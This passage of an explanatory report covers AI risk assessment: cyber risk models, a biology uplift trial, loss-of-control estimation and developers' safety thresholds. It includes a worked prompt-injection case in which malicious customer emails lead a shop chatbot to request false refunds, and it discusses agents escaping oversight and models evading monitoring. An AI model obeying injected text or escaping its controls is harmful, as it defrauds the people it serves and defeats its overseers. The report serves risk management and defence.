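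In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it, and the increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. The estimated risk fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled hackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent drop in risk therefore comes from how the software handled uncertainty.

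Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI and that defenders don't respond, both of which could make the estimates too high. The model allows for AI to increase the number of criminals but doesn't directly link that number to the chance of success. If more criminals try an attack when it is more likely to succeed, the estimated average loss could be too low.

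The experts gave ranges for average damage, so their estimates may also not allow enough for a few rare, enormous losses. A company that could survive ten ordinary attacks but not one disaster should assess the worst outcomes separately. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* reviews a measure from finance for doing this, called conditional value at risk.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent how a single factor affects several steps of an attack. It is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects. Each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. Learning that one event has happened changes the probabilities of related events.

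Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of criminal groups have a powerful AI tool. A group with the tool sends a convincing personal email 80% of the time and creates working malware 65% of the time. For other groups, the figures are 20% and 25%. Before a company sees any email, the chance that a given group can create working malware is 33%. If a convincing email then arrives, the chance that its sender has the tool rises from 20% to 50%, and the chance that the sender can create working malware rises to 45%. The email is evidence that the sender has the tool, which makes working malware more likely, even though the email doesn't cause the malware to work.

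SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but simplified. They give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but can't show how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI model creates an intolerable risk. Many AI developers have capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. Jackson and colleagues object that many of these thresholds depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence about real attacks. A Bayesian network could combine benchmark scores with the results of practice attacks and reports of crime, and the developer could update it as new evidence arrived.

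The case study is phishing. AI can make phishing messages more convincing, better targeted and more numerous, but it can also help defenders catch them. A benchmark score for writing would cover only how convincing the messages are, while a network can include all of these effects.

The drawback of a network is that it needs many probabilities. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 32, one for each combination, and there will be no data for most of them. The paper doesn't propose a definitive threshold, and a network can't determine how much risk is acceptable. But a network can help people who disagree about a threshold find out whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to take.

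### Checking an estimate with a trial

Some expert estimates can be tested directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also be useful for making a biological weapon. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a set of tasks, without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

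The main question was how many would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Chance could explain the gap between 12% and 6.6%, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the forecast of 27% and the observed 5.2%. A risk model that had used the 27% forecast for this step would have overstated both the step's probability and the expected loss by a factor of about five.

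The trial gives weaker evidence about how much AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The observed ratio was 0.79, but so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' figure. A later analysis of all the tasks together gave an estimate of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish them. A modeller should therefore lower the baseline but keep a wide range for the effect of AI.

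The measured effect of AI also depends heavily on the type of test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. Using that figure in a model of laboratory work would be a mistake, because answering a question about growing cells is different from keeping them alive. Hong and colleagues' result is limited to models from mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them.

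### Can anyone estimate the chance of losing control?

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci et al.) explains why it does not attempt such estimates for loss of control. Estimates for cyberattacks can take the steps of an attack from ATT&CK and many of the numbers from decades of records. For loss of control, there is no agreed way to divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, and no past catastrophes from which to calculate a base rate. Tests of how models tend to behave are also too immature to supply the missing probabilities. One member of the team, Jakub Kryś of SaferAI, also worked on the cyber study, so these objections do not reflect a general distrust of risk estimates.

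A short record without catastrophes is weak evidence of how likely one is. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ each year, the chance of $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. Even if $p$ were 63%, there would be a 5% chance of three years without a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks $p$ is that high, but they base this on their beliefs about AI systems, because the record alone can't rule it out.

Murray and colleagues agree that loss of control has no baseline without AI. They still expect their method to work for it, because a scenario would have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have not yet shown this, because all their detailed tests have been on cyberattacks.

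*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes adapting a method from industries such as nuclear power. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the assessor multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. The assessor then places the scenario in a grid with ten levels, using likelihood bands with stated odds. The bands cover whole orders of magnitude, so the assessor only has to choose between, say, one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

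Stating odds in wide bands is better than writing "unlikely", and it avoids the false precision of a figure such as 1.7%. But it doesn't resolve Carlucci and colleagues' objection. In a loss-of-control scenario, the middle probability would have to be the chance that the model acts against its developer's wishes, and no existing test can reliably estimate this, even to the nearest order of magnitude.

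*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tries to estimate the likelihood of losing control from test scores. It averages a model's scores separately for misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplies the three averages. Multiplication makes sense because a model that can't evade monitoring should remain controllable even if its motives are bad. But three averages of 0.5 give 0.125, which doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of losing control, because nobody knows how the scores relate to the frequency of real events. At most, the scores can help rank models.

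Minor losses of control are easier to count because they have already happened. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents with AI agents and finds that in 20 of them, the agent's surroundings could have stopped it but didn't. The paper treats every attempt at a task as ending in completion, a safe stop or an escape. Calculating the rate of escapes also requires knowing how much the agents were used, which a list of incidents doesn't show.

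A company can apply the formula for quiet years to its own agents' tasks. If the agents complete 3,000 similar tasks without an escape, the chance of an escape is below about one in 1,000 per task, with 95% confidence. This estimate is useful for similar tasks next month, but it doesn't apply to a new model or to tasks with much higher stakes. It also assumes that the agent isn't waiting for a better opportunity to escape.

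SaferAI's best argument for publishing uncertain numbers, even guesses, is that they let experts see exactly where they disagree. That is a good reason for researchers to keep making these estimates. But in a company's risk register, a manager may compare a guessed figure for loss of control with a ransomware figure based partly on police and insurance-style records of past losses. Until there is better evidence, a developer should put numbers on the parts it can test, such as how often its monitoring misses a planted violation, and leave the probability of a catastrophe blank. *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists that probability as a question for future research.

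## Turning threat assessments into thresholds, owners and reviews

AI developers have to decide whether to release a model even though nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that it will help someone build a biological weapon. The furniture shop has better figures for false refunds, but they are useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them. Both organisations can decide in advance what evidence will make them act. Developers of the most powerful models do this mainly with capability thresholds, and companies that use AI can do it with named owners and review dates.

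### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and twelve have done so. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which crossing a threshold triggers safeguards the company chose beforehand.

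Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The threshold for new weapons, CB-2, shows how the steps connect.

| Step | New chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates develops a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more |
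| What holds the team back today | It would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Capability threshold | The model can do the specialist's part of the work from start to finish |
| Test | Not fixed in advance. In practice, Anthropic uses studies with people and automated tasks |
| Safeguards | Filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, constant attempts to break the filters, and security against theft of the model |

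The second row matters most because it determines which capability the developer needs to test. A model that answers textbook questions perfectly would not remove the need for a rare specialist, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model has reached this threshold.

The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. Anthropic would count it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, AI advances by a factor of nine a year. At double speed, it would make two years' progress in one year, a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

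Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The plans and recommendations can differ a good deal. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security roughly strong enough to stop a routine operation by one of the world's leading hacking agencies, while it plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now and extend them to more uses.

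Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments a company won't keep. GovAI is probably right if the promises were going to fail anyway, but outsiders can't tell whether they were. They can still read Anthropic's plan as the commitment and the recommendations as an opinion.

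### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI. They grouped 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, into four equally weighted areas. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework did not mention it to 100% for exemplary treatment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may".

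| Company | Finding risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
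| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row shows a hypothetical company that copied the best treatment of each criterion from its competitors. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could immediately adopt the board committees and internal audits that banks use. It is narrowest in risk analysis, where there may be little good practice to copy.

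Few companies published the threat scenarios behind their thresholds. Meta described several, including one in which a model breaks into a fully patched company network without human help. Meta said a model could do this if it could solve complex hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The researchers call this the only published risk model in any of the frameworks. No company gave a probability or severity for its risk models.

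No company stated how well its safeguards against misuse had to work, for instance by requiring that attempts to get round a filter succeed less than 1% of the time. Without such a figure, a company can say it has applied the safeguards for a threshold, and nobody can show that they are too weak. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that were not already on its list, either.

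These scores warrant some caution. The criteria come from an earlier framework by Siméon Campos of SaferAI and others, and Campos also worked on the evaluation. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Two other assessments, which also count factors such as safety research, rank Google DeepMind above Meta. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The individual findings are more useful than the ranking because the researchers publish the quotation and reasoning behind each score, so anyone can check them.

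They also found that some companies had weakened their wording between versions without explaining why. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the next version referred only to substantial acceleration from historical rates. Google DeepMind also replaced the three councils it had named as responsible for decisions with an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. A company may have good reasons for such changes, so a log that gives the reasons is an easy improvement. Anthropic keeps such a log, and its April 2026 entry explains, for example, that the company had met two of its safety goals and replaced one of them with more detailed goals.

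### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos

A threshold is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has crossed it. Zhang recounts that in February 2026, after testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". The warning has proved correct for its later Mythos models.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, CB-1, because it could help people make known weapons, but had not crossed the higher one, CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

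Even a clear result would give little warning of a sudden jump in ability, because a test measures only the current model and the next one may be much better. The tests for CB-2 are also slow to repeat. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May, several models earlier.

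Anthropic acted before it had a clear result. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous work can look like ordinary research. This was a very restrictive safeguard for a threshold the model had officially not crossed, since it also shut out honest biologists.

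*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as evidence that the real decisions happen in a grey area below the threshold. It proposes keeping the thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. A developer might tighten its safeguards when a model can do one part of the specialist's job, well before it can do all of it.

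Warning levels would make decisions in the grey area easier to predict and criticise, but a single new version of a model could pass both the warning level and the threshold, leaving no warning. A block that applies from launch until tests show it is unnecessary works even if the tests give no warning. However, it also turns away honest users, and the developer has to decide how long to accept that.

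### Describing the attacker before releasing a model

A developer can't use this approach for an "open-weight" model, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. Zhang therefore argues that developers should describe the attackers they have in mind before testing a model, because the results depend on who is using it.

Most companies are vague about the attackers they have in mind. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the twelve companies' frameworks as of April 2026. Many use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Magic, a small AI developer, gives the most specific description: a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing power and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. Major open-weight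 developers such as DeepSeek have published no comparable framework.

Zhang proposes rating attackers on six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The two right-hand columns show Zhang's own examples: a radicalised biology researcher working alone and a group of five criminals who want money quickly.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
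| Skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Advances the field | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Organisation | One to four people doing everything | Institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
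| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both the researcher and the criminals, but they call for different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so quizzing the model on it would reveal little. A better test would have people with similar training use the model to plan a long project. The criminals lack knowledge of their target, so the developer should test whether the model can supply it over a few working sessions.

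An attacker's money and patience also affect how many attempts a test should allow. Suppose a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$$

which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for a hundred. A developer that allowed five attempts could conclude that the model was fairly safe, and be badly wrong about an attacker who can afford a hundred and recognise the one that worked.

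The tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer services, which fits the lowest tier for skill, but assigns the second tier. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but Zhang puts them in the tier for attackers who control their own. Since Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy, can apply it inconsistently, two evaluators should rate each attacker separately and compare their answers. The profiles also leave out motive and how many such people exist, so a developer can use them to design a test but not to estimate how often an attack will happen.

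### Who owns a threat in a company that uses AI

The furniture shop needs to know who will deal with the next false refund, not whether its rented model could replace a biologist. The best official guidance on assigning such responsibilities is for operators of power stations, waterworks and similar plants. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, advises these operators to agree roles with everyone involved, including the AI's maker, the equipment supplier and any contractor who connects the two, so that nobody argues about responsibility after an accident.

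A threat's owner should be someone who would bear the loss and can pay to prevent it. At the shop, that is the head of customer service, whose budget covers refunds and who can switch the chatbot off. The security manager would be a worse choice, because they can recommend a limit on refunds but usually can't impose one. The developer who builds a safeguard owns that task, but someone else should test the safeguard.

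The threat then has to appear where staff already find their tasks. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' trial wanted a link to their ticketing system, and the shop can make one by turning each safeguard into a ticket that closes only when the safeguard passes its test. Each ticket includes the number of the matching risk register entry, so anyone who later wants to remove the safeguard can see why it was added.

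Purchasing is the other place, because a buyer has more influence before signing a contract than after. CISA recommends that buyers require suppliers to:

- explain which AI features a product contains and where the model runs
- report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- state how they will use the customer's data
- let the customer switch AI features off

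The guidance also includes an invented example of a company considering AI to predict failures in a generator. Before buying anything, the company writes down that the system must detect likely failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and seldom raise false alarms. The company can later test the system against these requirements, which may also show that a simpler product would do.

CISA also advises operators to decide in advance when they will go back to a system without AI, for example if the AI's performance falls below a set level. This is a capability threshold in reverse, because the operator withdraws a model that isn't capable enough. The shop might have staff take over all refunds if the chatbot gets more than one in fifty wrong in a week.

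### What reopens an assessment

CISA tells operators to update their threat models regularly with attacks specific to AI. Scheduled reviews are a useful minimum, but some events should prompt a review sooner.

| Event | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | Repeats the tests, because the new model may obey instructions that the old one ignored |
| The chatbot gets a new tool, such as changing delivery addresses | Adds it to the diagram and looks for new losses |
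| The chatbot gets a new data source, such as product reviews | Finds out whether strangers can write to it |
| An incident, at the shop or at a similar company | Checks whether the same route exists and whether the rating was too low |

Someone has to notice these events. The second and third start inside the shop, so it can add a question to its software change request form about whether the change gives the chatbot a new tool or source, and a "yes" can reopen the ticket. The first is harder to notice because the provider controls it. A bank may be able to negotiate a month's notice of a new model. A small shop probably can't, but it can run its test emails automatically every week, which will also reveal changes that the provider thought too minor to mention.

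### One entry, from the email to the review

Here is how the shop might record prompt injection through customer email. The entry and the test results are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System element | The path from the mail reader through the chatbot to the refund service |
| Scenario | A customer whose order arrived safely sends an email containing text that makes the chatbot order a refund |
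| Loss | Up to £50 each time |
| Rating | Medium. About thirty cases a year at £40 each, or £1,200 |
| Safeguard | The refund service pays automatically only if the goods are back in the warehouse or the courier has reported the parcel lost. Staff decide all other requests |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Test | Twenty malicious emails about orders that arrived safely, and twenty honest claims. No malicious email earns a refund, and every honest customer gets one within two days |
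| Review | 1 March, or after a new model, tool, data source or false refund |

The developer builds the rule in a week, and the security manager runs the test on a copy of the system, with staff handling requests as usual. Six of the twenty malicious emails get the chatbot to request a refund. The refund service pays none of these requests automatically and passes all six to staff, who approve two. The chatbot had summarised both emails as "customer reports damage", and the staff relied on those summaries.

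The test has found a weakness that nobody would have seen in the table. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar worry from interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. Their main problem is usually false alarms, but as they hand more work to language models, they worry more about missing real attacks because they rely on the model too much. The interviews can't show how often this happens, but the shop can measure that for itself.

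The head of customer service changes the screen so that staff see the delivery record and the customer's own email beside the chatbot's summary. In a second test, staff reject every malicious request and pay all the honest ones on time. The shop closes the ticket, and the entry now includes the results of both tests. The shop keeps the rating at medium until it has three months of real refunds to compare with the estimate.

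In February the provider replaces the model, and the chatbot now falls for fourteen of the twenty emails in the weekly test. No money goes out, because the refund service still checks the goods. But more than twice as many malicious requests will now reach the staff, who may start approving them without looking. The owner therefore brings the March review forward and checks a sample of recent approvals.

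### When the documents satisfy only the auditor

A company could fill in every field of that table without preventing any false refunds. An auditor who checks only that each risk has an owner and a date would still be satisfied. Managers might also take fewer precautions because they believed the problem was solved, in which case the register would do more harm than good.

The same can happen with developers' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, or with an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised a yearly outside review but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company can also ignore its own framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had committed to sharing the results. An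 earlier draft of its framework set specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in tests of hacking ability, but the final version left them out.

Laws can make this worse by giving companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million, which also gives the developer a reason to keep the promises it does make.

Still, publishing a commitment makes failures visible to outsiders, even if it doesn't prevent them. Outsiders could criticise xAI over Grok 4 only because it had published a commitment, and they noticed that Google DeepMind's wording had become vaguer because the earlier version was public. This benefit depends on outsiders being free to report what they find, but all twelve companies scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

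The most convincing evidence that an assessment matters is a decision that hurt the company's business. Blocking almost all biology questions at the launch of Fable 5 is one example, and a delayed release would be another. Failed tests are also a good sign if the company recorded them and then changed something, as the shop did after its staff approved two false refunds. If every test in a register passed first time, some of the tests were probably too easy. Dates help as well, because a threshold does little to constrain a company that set it after seeing the results.

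Results are even better evidence, but they need a fair comparison. Suppose the shop pays eight false refunds in the three months before the safeguard and two in the three months after it, while the mail archive shows that malicious emails fell from 400 to 100. In both periods 2% of the emails succeeded, so the safeguard has made no difference. False refunds fell by three-quarters because the fraudsters have gone elsewhere for now.
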